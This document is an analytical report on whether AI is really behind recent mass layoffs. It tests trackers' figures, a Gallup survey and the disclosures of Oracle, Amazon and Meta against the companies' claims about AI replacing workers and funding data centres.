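Stanislava Savisheva, an analyst at TradingPlatforms, concluded that markets now treat mass layoffs as "a sign of discipline" if the company presents them as a pivot to AI. The site pointed to share price gains at three companies. According to IANS, Cisco's shares rose 17% in after-hours trading, Monday.com's rose 2.3%, and those of the software company ServiceNow rose roughly 9% over the following week.

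Three examples are far too few to support this. They also cover different lengths of time, and companies often publish other news alongside a layoff. ServiceNow announced around the time of its cuts that its AI products had passed $1 billion in annual contract value, and that news could have raised the share price without any layoffs.

A proper test would be an event study, which measures how much a share price moves beyond what the overall market's movement would lead one to expect. If a company's shares rise 9% in a week when shares in similar companies gain 6%, only about three percentage points are left to explain. Researchers would compare companies that mentioned AI when announcing layoffs with similar companies that didn't. They would also need to separate out layoffs announced on the same day as quarterly results. TradingPlatforms made none of these adjustments or comparisons in its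 three examples.

But the AI washing argument does not depend on the result of such a study. Executives who expect investors to like an AI story have a motive to tell one, even if that expectation is wrong.

### Why an employer might leave AI out

Employers also have reasons to play AI down. Andy Challenger said in August that naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors but drive away current and prospective employees, as Blumenfeld reported. He thinks this tension explains why companies have gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively. He expects them to become more careful again as regulations take shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

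Montefiore's new contract with the nurses' union requires the hospital to meet union leaders if it is replacing workers with AI. That gives the hospital a practical reason to describe new software in other terms, whether or not it did so. Intuit denied that its 3,000 layoffs were about AI while it was reorganising around AI. A different answer would have caused anger, which the company had no obvious reason to invite.

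Employers can also label such cuts "restructuring", which can describe almost any change in how a company works. In August it was the leading reason in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' count, with 16,173 cuts, while AI fell to fourth place. Some of those employers may have been reorganising around AI without saying so, and some of the cuts attributed to AI may have been caused by weak sales. The table of reasons doesn't show how common either was.

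The same employer may tell investors about AI on an earnings call and tell the workers it dismisses that their department is being reorganised.

### What laid-off workers say

*U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) describes a Gallup poll of unemployed adults in the United States from the first quarter of 2026. Six percent said they were out of work because of a layoff, and four in five of that group had lost their jobs within the past year. When Gallup asked the laid-off respondents to describe in their own words the main reason they had been let go, 1% named AI or automation.

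Gallup's figure differs sharply from Challenger's 40% for May, but Gallup carried out its survey before most of the spring surge. In the twelve months to the end of March, Challenger attributed at most 82,481 of 926,684 announced cuts to AI, or about 9%.

The rest of the gap may come from the kinds of layoffs that each source covers. Challenger's count leaves out most layoffs. James and Pendell cite a US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, while Challenger counted 60,620 announced cuts that month. The 15,341 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI equal only about 0.8% of the Bureau's figure. The comparison is rough, because the Bureau's figure includes people dismissed for poor conduct, and some announced cuts take years. Still, both sources could be right, since large employers may cite AI often even if it is a rare reason for job loss overall.

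Gallup's 1% may reflect a handful of answers, because only a small fraction of the unemployed qualified for the question. Gallup also asked only people who were still unemployed, which leaves out anyone who was laid off and quickly found other work. Only 13% of the laid-off workers came from the technology industry, about double its share of the employed workforce, so the 1% mostly describes other industries.

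Workers may also be unaware that AI played a part. Many of Gallup's respondents mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and James and Pendell note that AI may have influenced those decisions without anyone telling the workers. A recruiter whose employer closes her team to help pay for data centres will see an ordinary budget cut. A programmer may lose his job before his colleagues start using the AI tools that let a smaller team do the work. Workers can also wrongly blame AI if they believe a chief executive who cites it for a decision made on other grounds.

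The survey also provides indirect evidence that does not depend on workers knowing why they were laid off. Technical and professional workers made up 37% of those laid off, the same as their share of the whole workforce. If AI had already been replacing these workers on a large scale, their share of layoffs should have been higher.

In technology, people who had used AI at work less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who had used it at least monthly. Employers may be keeping staff because they use AI, or regular users may hold jobs that companies want to keep for other reasons. In the workforce as a whole, the link between low AI use and layoffs remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in skills or type of role could still explain it.

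## Oracle: 21,000 fewer staff during a data centre buildout

Oracle built its business on database software and now also rents AI computing power to customers such as OpenAI. In the fiscal year from June 2025 to May 2026, its workforce shrank by about 21,000 people, or 13%, while its capital expenditure more than doubled. Many reports describe Oracle as the clearest example of a company cutting staff to fund data centres. Oracle publishes enough figures to test that description.

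### From the restructuring plan to the annual report

Oracle's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2025) for the three months to August 2025 already included the restructuring plan behind the cuts. Oracle expected the plan to cost up to $1.6 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that records large restructurings, reported that the company announced more than 3,000 job cuts worldwide in September 2025. Those cuts affected the cloud infrastructure division and Oracle Health, which sells medical-records software.

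In February 2026 Oracle said it intended to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity. Oracle (2026) reported that it had raised $30 billion of this within days. Investors were uneasy about the borrowing, and by 9 March the shares had lost about 20% since the start of the year. That month Bloomberg (2026) reported that Oracle was planning a hiring freeze in its cloud unit and job cuts across several divisions, partly in roles where it expected AI to reduce the need for staff. Oracle then raised the expected cost of its restructuring plan to $2.1 billion, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026).

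At the end of March, Oracle employees in the United States, Canada, India and other countries began receiving dismissal emails at about 6 a.m. US Eastern time, and the company soon locked them out of its internal systems. City AM's *Oracle chops headcount as AI reshapes Big Tech workforce* quotes a passage from the email that cites "current business needs" and a "broader organisational change" but does not mention AI. Those dismissed included engineers, managers and directors in security, sales and the business-software division NetSuite, according to CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security* (2026). Oracle declined to comment on the layoffs, so outsiders had to estimate how many people it had dismissed.

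Oracle had recorded $982 million of restructuring costs by the end of February, before the March emails. This was more than half of the total for the fiscal year. If all that money had gone to the 3,000 people in the September announcement, it would have come to over $300,000 each. Either Oracle had already cut many more jobs than it announced, or it had set money aside for people it would dismiss in March, since accounting rules often require a company to record severance before paying it.

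### Which jobs disappeared

Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed on 22 June, lists approximately 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May, down from the figure of about 162,000 it had reported a year earlier. Both reports break down the workforce in the same way, rounded to the nearest thousand, so readers can compare them to see where it shrank.

| | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change in % |
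|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |
| **All employees** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **−21,000** | **−13%** |
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
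| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | too small to say |

More than half of the net reduction in staff, 12,000 jobs, was outside the United States, although the American workforce shrank by a larger percentage. Oracle does not break down the 12,000 by country. Employees posted about dismissals in countries including India, Canada and Mexico, but their posts are not enough to work out a total for any country.

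If AI had replaced people on a large scale, the heaviest job losses should have been in work that AI does well, such as programming and routine administration. Research and development, where most of the programmers probably work, shrank only slightly faster than the company as a whole. General and administrative staff, such as those in finance and human resources, shrank more slowly. Among the bigger groups, sales and marketing shrank by the largest percentage. Oracle's revenue from new software licences fell 9% in the year, while revenue from cloud infrastructure rose 77%, much of it from a few very large customers. A company making that change may need fewer salespeople whether or not they use AI.

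These broad categories don't show the cuts at Oracle Health, the business that may have lost the most people. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that the unit cut 8,000 to 10,000 employees, according to The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026). Oracle created the unit from Cerner, a medical-records company it bought for $28.3 billion. If the estimate is right, this one acquired business accounts for a large share of the cuts, which would suggest a decision about that business more than a general replacement of staff with AI. The estimate is hard to check because Oracle doesn't publish a separate headcount for the unit.

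In a more direct example of replacement, Oracle reportedly handed the workload of 47 database administrators in Austin to automated systems supervised by three senior architects. The Next Web repeats this account from *Time* but could not confirm it from Oracle's disclosures. Even if it is accurate, it explains at most a few dozen of the 21,000 lost jobs.

### What Oracle told investors about AI

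Oracle wrote in its annual report that adopting and deploying AI across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", a sentence that many news outlets reported. The Next Web concluded that the filing "explicitly blames AI" for the job cuts and puts in writing that AI is replacing workers.

The sentence comes from the section on risk factors, in which a company lists things that could hurt its business. It belongs to a passage warning that repeated restructurings can be disruptive. Just before it, Oracle says that it adjusts its workforce in response to:

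- management changes
- product changes
- performance issues
- changes in strategies
- acquisitions
- other internal and external considerations

Oracle then adds AI to this list. It does not say how many jobs each reason accounts for, so the passage would be accurate whether AI had removed 200 jobs or 15,000, but not if it had removed none. Oracle says the reductions have already taken place, although risk factors often describe things that might happen.

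Elsewhere in the same report, Oracle explains the restructuring plan differently, saying that most of its initiatives supported the company's continued focus on developing, selling and delivering cloud products. Oracle also says it spent some of the savings on staff and locations better suited to that business. The plan shifted resources within the company, and AI plays a part because the cloud business is growing mainly through AI customers.

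Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, made a stronger case for replacement in March. Computer Weekly (2026) quotes him as saying that AI coding tools were "enabling smaller engineering teams" to deliver more complete products faster. The fall of 7,000 in research and development staff is consistent with that, but it could also have happened because Oracle stopped developing some of its older products. Sicilia did not say how many jobs the tools had made unnecessary.

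Rising sales do not prove that Oracle's remaining programmers are producing more, either. Cloud infrastructure and cloud applications accounted for nearly all of the revenue growth, with infrastructure contributing most of it. Oracle earns infrastructure revenue largely by renting out machines, so sales could rise even if those programmers produced less than before.

### Did the job cuts pay for the data centres?

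In Oracle's annual report, the cost of the layoffs looks small beside the other changes in the company's finances that year.

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 |
| Net income | 12.4 | 17.1 |
| New senior notes (long-term debt) | 14.0 | 43.0 |
| Interest expense | 3.6 | 4.6 |
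| Restructuring and other costs | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Oracle was profitable, and its operations brought in 54% more cash than the year before. It covered the shortfall in free cash flow mainly by borrowing. The $43.0 billion of new notes left it with more cash at the end of the year than at the start. Some of the notes are not due until 2066.

The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) describes cutting payroll as one way Oracle found money for the buildout. The savings depend on the average cost of a job, which Oracle does not publish, so the calculation below assumes $200,000 a year in pay, shares, benefits and other costs. That is lower than the $300,000 assumed earlier for Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft together, because about two-thirds of Oracle's employees work outside the United States.

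If each job cost $200,000 a year, cutting 21,000 would save Oracle $4.2 billion annually, about 8% of its capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 and 18% of its free cash flow shortfall. At $300,000 each, the saving would be $6.3 billion, or 11% of capital expenditure. In either case, Oracle could have kept every employee and still built most of its data centres with borrowed money.

TD Cowen's estimate is much higher, at $8 billion to $10 billion a year. That implies a saving of roughly $380,000 to $480,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs, which is hard to believe. Oracle's operating expenses in fiscal 2026, excluding restructuring and the amortisation of past acquisitions, were $43.2 billion. That is only about $285,000 per employee, based on average headcount, and it includes data centre leases, electricity and equipment as well as staff. The bank had projected 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts before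 the March layoffs, so its savings estimate may assume more cuts than Oracle made.

Oracle could have realised little of the savings in fiscal 2026. Cutting a job at the end of March would have saved two months' pay before the fiscal year ended, and severance would usually have cost more than that. Sales and marketing expenses fell by $320 million, mainly because of lower staff costs. But employee-related costs in research and development rose by $234 million, even though the department ended the year with 7,000 fewer people. At the assumed cost per job, the savings would take about five months to cover the year's restructuring costs.

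The argument that the layoffs help to fund AI is stronger when the savings are compared with Oracle's interest payments instead of the one-time cost of its data centres, because wage savings and interest both recur every year. At the rates listed in the annual report, the $43.0 billion of new notes costs about $2.4 billion a year in interest. A lasting saving of $4.2 billion a year would cover that with $1.8 billion to spare. The layoffs did not pay for the buildout, but they could make its debt considerably easier to carry, which matters because Oracle depends on lenders' confidence.

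Oracle warns in its annual report that its data centre commitments may require large payments before the revenue arrives, which could increase its need for outside financing or force it to reduce or delay other investments. The report does not say that Oracle cut jobs for this reason. The figures can put an upper limit on how much the cuts contributed to funding the buildout, but they cannot establish what executives intended.

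### Why the trackers' figures are higher

TrueUp's figure of 30,000 and TradingPlatforms' 25,254 are well above the net fall in headcount of about 21,000. Layoffs.fyi's figure of close to 21,000 probably comes from the annual report, which would make it a net change, like its entry for Dell.

The 30,000 figure most likely comes from early estimates. According to DevStyler, TD Cowen had projected that Oracle could eventually cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, and the top of that range matches TrueUp's entry. TrueUp's total for March was almost 50,000, which suggests that it added the Oracle figure that month, long before Oracle published a headcount. The projection is well established, but TrueUp's use of it is a guess. The origin of TradingPlatforms' figure of 25,254 is less clear. Such an exact number looks like the sum of several smaller counts, although TradingPlatforms may have obtained it in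 another way.

Some employees tried to estimate the size of the March layoffs from an internal Slack workspace, where they said the number of users fell from about 165,000 to 155,000 that week. This would put the first wave at about 10,000 people. But 165,000 is more than Oracle's entire workforce the previous May, so the count may have included contractors or old accounts. Oracle also may not have removed all laid-off employees from Slack at once.

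Hiring could also explain part of the gap, since Oracle continued to recruit. It filled 20% of its open positions above entry level with existing employees, which implies that outsiders took many of the others. But Oracle does not publish how many people it hired or how many left through attrition, so the number of layoffs could be higher or lower than 21,000.

Firm evidence on notice periods covers only a small group of employees. RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026) reported that Oracle filed a WARN notice for 491 employees in Washington state, with their layoffs taking effect on 1 June. The official headcount of 141,000 was dated one day earlier, so it should still include them. These 491 employees account for only about 5% of the difference between TrueUp's figure and the net fall, but employees in other states and countries may have been in the same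 position.

The periods also differ. Oracle's fiscal year began in June 2025, so the fall of 21,000 includes people who left that autumn, whom a count for calendar 2026 should exclude. This makes the gap harder to explain, because the trackers' figures are higher even though, at least until June, they covered a shorter period. Oracle could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing its hires, resignations and dismissals separately.

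### Further cuts since June

During the summer, after the annual report was published, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* described a report that the company was planning another round, with double-digit percentage cuts to some teams.

On 10 September Oracle (2026) announced that revenue in the three months to August had risen 30% to $19.3 billion, with cloud infrastructure up 121%. *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told analysts that "simplification and efficiency actions" were helping to protect profit margins. Her claim is more modest than the idea that layoffs pay for data centres, and it fits the size of the savings better.

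The next day Oracle added another $700 million to the expected cost of its restructuring plan for actions it still expected to take, bringing the total to about $2.8 billion. The filing also linked AI to the plan more closely than the annual report had. Some of the plan's costs relate to introducing AI in certain functions, according to 金融界's *一边加码AI投入一边努力控费！甲骨文(ORCL.US)2026财年重组成本再增7亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Again, "some" could mean a small part of the total or most of it.

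Oracle began dismissing staff on Monday 14 September. It told them that their roles had been eliminated in a "broader organizational change", almost the same phrase as in March, and that this was their last working day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*). *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) found cuts at NetSuite, the former Cerner business and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, based on dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said they had lost their jobs. Oracle Cloud Infrastructure is the fastest-growing division, so the company was not simply moving jobs from old products to the cloud. It was still hiring for AI and data centre roles, according to *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026).

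Oracle did not disclose the size of the September round. In fiscal 2026 the company spent about $85,000 on restructuring for each net job lost. At that rate, the extra $700 million would cover about 8,000 more jobs. This estimate is rough because severance varies widely between countries and some of the money may pay for cancelled contracts.

Oracle's spending on data centres has grown by much more than it could save on wages. Capital expenditure reached $28.5 billion in the three months to August, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion over the full fiscal year. It expects customers to repay $20 billion to $25 billion of that. Oracle might save $4.2 billion a year by employing 21,000 fewer people, which would pay for about two weeks of construction and equipment at the rate it spent in those three months.

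## Amazon: 30,000 office jobs cut in two rounds

Amazon, the online retailer and cloud computing company, cut about 30,000 office jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026, the largest reduction of office staff in its history. Unlike Oracle, which said very little about its layoffs, Amazon has explained its cuts several times, but the explanations do not all match.

### One plan, announced twice

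On 28 October 2025 Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, told staff that the company would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. On 28 January 2026 she announced about 16,000 more, writing that many teams had settled their changes in October and others had only now finished (Amazon, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) had reported six days before the January message that managers could choose to cut in October or wait until the new year, so the two rounds were largely one plan.

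Trackers date layoffs by when they were announced, so only the second round of 16,000 counts toward 2026. Including the first round would add 14,000 people, or 7% of TrueUp's total for the year.

A count based on when people left would differ. According to the database *US WARN layoff notices*, the October cuts in Washington state took effect from 26 January 2026 and the January cuts from 28 April, so most of the Washington employees in both rounds probably left in 2026. Some may not have left at all, because Amazon gave most of its US staff 90 days to find another job inside the company.

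| Round | Jobs | Share of about 350,000 office staff | Share of about 1.57 million employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| January 2026 | 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both | 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |

The percentages differ so much because more than three-quarters of Amazon's employees do not have office jobs. Most work in warehouses, as DW noted, and these cuts did not apply to them. The 8.6% figure better reflects the risk to office workers, but it is based on an old headcount. Amazon last published its corporate headcount in early 2023, according to GeekWire (2026), a Seattle technology news site. If that headcount had fallen to 320,000 by October 2025, the two rounds would have removed 9.4% of corporate staff.

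### Smaller cuts later in the year

Galetti wrote in January that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan", though each team would keep making adjustments. Amazon has since made several small cuts but has not announced another on that scale.

In August, Amazon gave notice to 121 people in Washington state, ranging from entry-level engineers to a vice president in the legal department (Schlosser, 2026, *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*). In October, it cut fewer than 1,000 office jobs in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, mostly in the division that runs its main shopping site (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). In November, it gave notice for about 95 jobs in Washington. The company confirmed that these were part of the October cut (Bishop, 2026, *Filing*), so a tracker that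 added them would count them twice.

The latest cut came on 1 December, in the teams for Kindle, books, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to organisations. Reuters put it at fewer than 1,000 jobs and GeekWire at a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon told KIRO 7 only that it was a "relatively small number of roles" (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026).

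### What Amazon said about the reasons

In a June 2025 memo, which Amazon published in full, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the company would "need fewer people doing some of the jobs" that exist today and more people doing other types of work. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

Four months later Galetti announced the first round. CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* quotes her calling AI the most transformative technology since the internet because it lets companies innovate much faster. This argument about speed gives a company a reason to want a simpler organisation even if software cannot do the work of anyone the company dismisses.

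Jassy played down even this role for AI on an earnings call a few days later. He attributed the cuts to "culture" and said they were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven — not right now, at least", according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*.

He gave a similar account at Davos in January 2026. *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that he blamed pandemic hiring for too many layers of management and complained of "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting". He also said that Amazon was not replacing the people it laid off with AI. In her message the following week, Galetti wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy and did not mention AI. In December 2026 the company again denied that AI was behind its latest cuts, according to *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says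 AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026).

Jassy's denial is compatible with his forecast that AI would reduce the workforce over several years, because he qualified the denial with "not right now." If both statements are true, the reductions due to AI were still to come after the first 14,000 job cuts. His denial is harder to reconcile with Galetti's account. She gave AI a prominent place in the October announcement, and within days he said it had hardly mattered.

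His claim that the cuts were not financial is also hard to reconcile with her message. California Insider quotes her as writing that the changes would help ensure "we're investing in our biggest bets". Moving money from one part of a company to another is a financial decision, even when the company is not short of cash.

The claim about overhiring is more plausible at Amazon than at many companies. Outlook Business cites a report that Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022. If it reached about 350,000, Amazon added roughly 230,000 office staff in five years. The 27,000 people it laid off in 2022 and 2023 and the 30,000 in the two later rounds equal about a quarter of that increase. Much of the growth must have served a larger business, but some surplus staff could have remained after the first layoffs. The decline also began before Jassy's memo. KUOW, a Seattle radio station,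 cites a GeekWire analysis that found Amazon's headcount in Washington state shrank for the first time between 2023 and 2024.

### Engineers, managers and the "fewer layers" account

The notices for Washington, where Amazon has its main headquarters, list the jobs by title. They cover 2,303 jobs in the first round and 2,198 in the second, together about 9% of the roughly 50,000 corporate staff in the Seattle region. The worldwide figure is 8.6%, so Amazon seems to have cut office jobs in its home state at about the same rate as elsewhere.

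GeekWire found more than 600 software development engineers among the 2,303 layoffs in the Washington notice. They were the largest group, at over a quarter of the total. Asianet Newsable counted more than 500 management roles, or about 22%. Some early coverage took the talk of layers literally. *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Amazon had laid off 14,000 middle managers, which the notice rules out.

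Amazon does not publish how many managers it had before the cuts, so it is unclear whether 22% is a high share. If it had one manager for every seven other office workers, managers would have been 12.5% of the office staff. Their share of the cuts would then be about 1.7 times their share of the staff, which would support Amazon's account. But many people called "product manager" or "program manager" run a project and supervise nobody. If that were true of half of the 500, real managers would account for only about 11% of the cuts and would no longer be overrepresented.

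The January notice supports the account somewhat better. GeekWire noticed many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in the software and product teams and concluded that Amazon was removing layers of oversight as well as the people below them. The list also includes directors of finance, software development and research science. Yet CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* found hundreds of software engineers at the three numbered grades, including the lowest. Amazon may have dismissed some of the junior engineers, who are not a layer of management, because it merged teams to need fewer managers, but "fewer layers" doesn't fully describe a round in which more than half of the Washington cuts fell on core product and engineering teams.

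In California, state notices for the January round list 769 jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area and 256 in Southern California, according to People Matters. Briefly's *Huge Amazon layoff hits 27 California offices* reports that software engineers were again hit hard, alongside designers, marketers, data scientists and various managers. None of the notices announced an office closure. In the October round, engineers made up nearly 40% of the more than 4,700 layoffs listed in notices from Washington, California, New York and New Jersey, according to a CNBC analysis cited by NDTV.

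Heavy cuts among engineers would be consistent with AI replacing them. But engineers are a large part of Amazon's office staff, so cutting every role at the same rate would also eliminate many engineering jobs, and Amazon does not disclose the engineers' exact share. The first round also included a significant number of recruiters and human resources staff, which suggests that Amazon expected to hire less. The layoff notices do not show how much each of these causes contributed, and they cover only a minority of the jobs cut. Washington and California together account for about 3,200 of the 16,000 jobs cut in January.

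The small cut of October 2026 looks more like replacement by AI, judging by the type of work. It affected customer service, seller support and retail engineering, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). Jassy wrote in his 2025 memo that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and that nearly half a million sellers were using its AI services. This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has shown that the chatbot took over the work of the people who left.

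### Spending and hiring

Amazon's capital expenditure more than doubled while the layoffs were under way, from $34.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (CRN, *Amazon Q3 Results*, 2025) to $75.9 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”!亚马逊电话会*, 2026). About a week after the January layoffs, Amazon announced plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. In July it raised the figure to $220 billion, which Jassy attributed mainly to the higher cost of memory chips (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, 2026).

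At the $300,000 per job assumed earlier, the 30,000 cuts would save Amazon $9 billion a year, about 4% of its capital expenditure for 2026. The July increase of $20 billion in that spending was more than twice the annual savings, so higher memory chip prices may have used up more than a year of savings from the largest layoff in the company's history.

A $9 billion saving looks more important when compared with Amazon's free cash flow. That was $38.2 billion in 2024, but Amazon (2026) reported $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026. Managers could see the fall coming when they planned the cuts, so they had a financial motive, although this does not show that Jassy was wrong to call the first round "not really financially driven".

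The layoffs cost Amazon relatively little. In the third quarter of 2025, before announcing any of the cuts, it recorded $1.8 billion in costs for planned job cuts. If that covered only the first round, it came to about $129,000 a job, which Amazon would save in about five months at the assumed cost of an employee.

Galetti promised in January that Amazon would keep hiring in "strategic areas", but gave no numbers. Total headcount is little help in checking this, because ordinary changes in the warehouse workforce can hide the loss of 30,000 office jobs. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, headcount rose by 32,000, from 1.546 million to 1.578 million, according to EcommerceBytes (2025), which is more than both rounds of layoffs together. Amazon also planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 a year earlier, but these jobs are temporary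 and headcount figures exclude them.

### What employees said about AI

Matt McClain, who joined Amazon in 2020 to help predict how many employees it would need, lost his job in the first round. The account he gave Nickelsburg mostly supports the company's. He said Amazon hired the people it needed during the pandemic and then needed fewer, especially recruiters. But he also saw "a forcing mechanism" in the expectation that staff would become more efficient by using AI.

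Two senior employees, who asked Nickelsburg not to name them, said managers expected people to use AI to make up for lost colleagues. Screenshots showed a dashboard on which managers allegedly tracked how often employees used AI tools. Both employees expected the data to count in their performance reviews, but an Amazon spokesperson said the company does not use such data in evaluations.

These employees describe Amazon cutting the jobs first, then leaving the remaining staff to cover the work with whatever tools they had. Jassy could then truthfully say that Amazon had not replaced anyone with AI when it made the cuts, even if AI did part of their work afterwards. But three people are a small sample of Amazon's hundreds of thousands of office workers, and their accounts do not establish whether the tools filled the gap or the remaining staff worked harder.

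## Meta: 8,000 laid off and 7,000 moved to AI work

On 20 May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and in the same week moved about 7,000 others into new AI units. Its executives had been planning since January for AI to take over much of the company's daily work. There is therefore much better evidence of an intention to replace people at Meta than at Oracle or Amazon, but little sign that AI then did the work.

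### From the January cuts to the May layoffs

Meta made its first cuts of the year in January, when it laid off roughly 1,000 people at Reality Labs, its virtual reality hardware division, according to Claw Times (2026), a small website citing CNBC. In March, Meta laid off hundreds more people at Facebook, Reality Labs, global operations and sales. These second-hand figures are less reliable than those for May, which Meta confirmed. Reality Labs' losses hardly changed after the January cut, at $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with $8.7 billion a year earlier.

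In mid-March Reuters reported that Meta might lay off at least 20% of its staff, which the company dismissed as "speculative". On 23 April Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told employees in a memo that the company would cut 10% of them on 20 May and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the memo to NPR. The 8,000 layoffs equal more than a quarter of the 28,889 that Layoffs.fyi counted worldwide in May.

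Meta's plans had changed substantially. If it had filled the 6,000 open roles and dismissed nobody, it would have had about 84,000 employees, but the April plan implied about 70,000.

After the layoffs, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". This statement did not rule out smaller cuts in individual divisions.

### Paying for AI, or needing fewer people

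Gale gave different reasons for the cuts in two memos less than four weeks apart. In April she wrote that Meta wanted to run more efficiently and offset its investments, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Biggest Layoff of 2026 Is Confirmed to Start Next Month* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) identified the investments as heavy spending on AI. On 18 May she wrote that many parts of the company could now "operate with a flatter structure with smaller teams", as quoted in HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*. She expected this to make Meta more productive, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

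The April argument holds even if Meta gets less done with fewer people, as long as it values the AI spending more than the lost work, while the May argument depends on the smaller teams keeping up.

In January Meta's finance chief told investors that the company expected higher operating income in 2026 than in 2025, even with capital expenditure of $115–135 billion. The finance chief repeated the profit target in July, although the spending forecast had risen to $130–145 billion. The July outlook did not mention the layoffs, but a smaller payroll would make the target easier to reach.

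If each job costs Meta $300,000 to $500,000 a year, cutting 8,000 would save $2.4–4 billion annually. That is about 2% to 3% of the $135–145 billion in capital expenditure that the company forecast in October for 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The range goes above the $300,000 assumed for Amazon because Meta's share awards alone cost nearly $180,000 per employee in the first half of the year, though a few very large packages for AI specialists probably raise that average.

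Meta's share awards also cost $2.8 billion more in the second quarter than a year earlier, although headcount had fallen by 1%. At $300,000 a job, the layoffs would save less than that in a whole year. Some of the savings may therefore have gone to other employees instead of data centres.

Meta was not short of cash when Gale announced the cuts. Its free cash flow was $12.4 billion in the first quarter, then fell to $0.8 billion in the second and minus $2.1 billion in the third. Its operating margin halved in the third quarter, mostly because of a $10 billion legal settlement over the safety of young users, so the drop is a poor guide to the cost of AI. Without the settlement, the margin would have been about 35%, based on Gerut's figures, compared with 40% a year earlier.

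### Project OT

The idea behind the smaller teams came from a plan that Zuckerberg and other executives drew up at a retreat in Hawaii in January. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes it from internal documents and interviews. Under Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would oversee them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision.)

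Executives explored shrinking many teams by up to 60%. Some people would move to new units and others would lose their jobs, in waves in May and November. One human resources executive projected that the cuts would be at least as large as those Meta had made three years earlier, which were around 25%. Meta would also close vacancies and push out people it considered poor performers.

Meta confirmed the project existed, according to *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the Reuters investigation in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. The company described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priorities such as producing training data for its AI models. It said that the 60% figure applied only to some teams in the most drastic scenarios, that several major units were exempt, and that it had always considered redeploying people instead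 of laying them off. It declined to name the teams.

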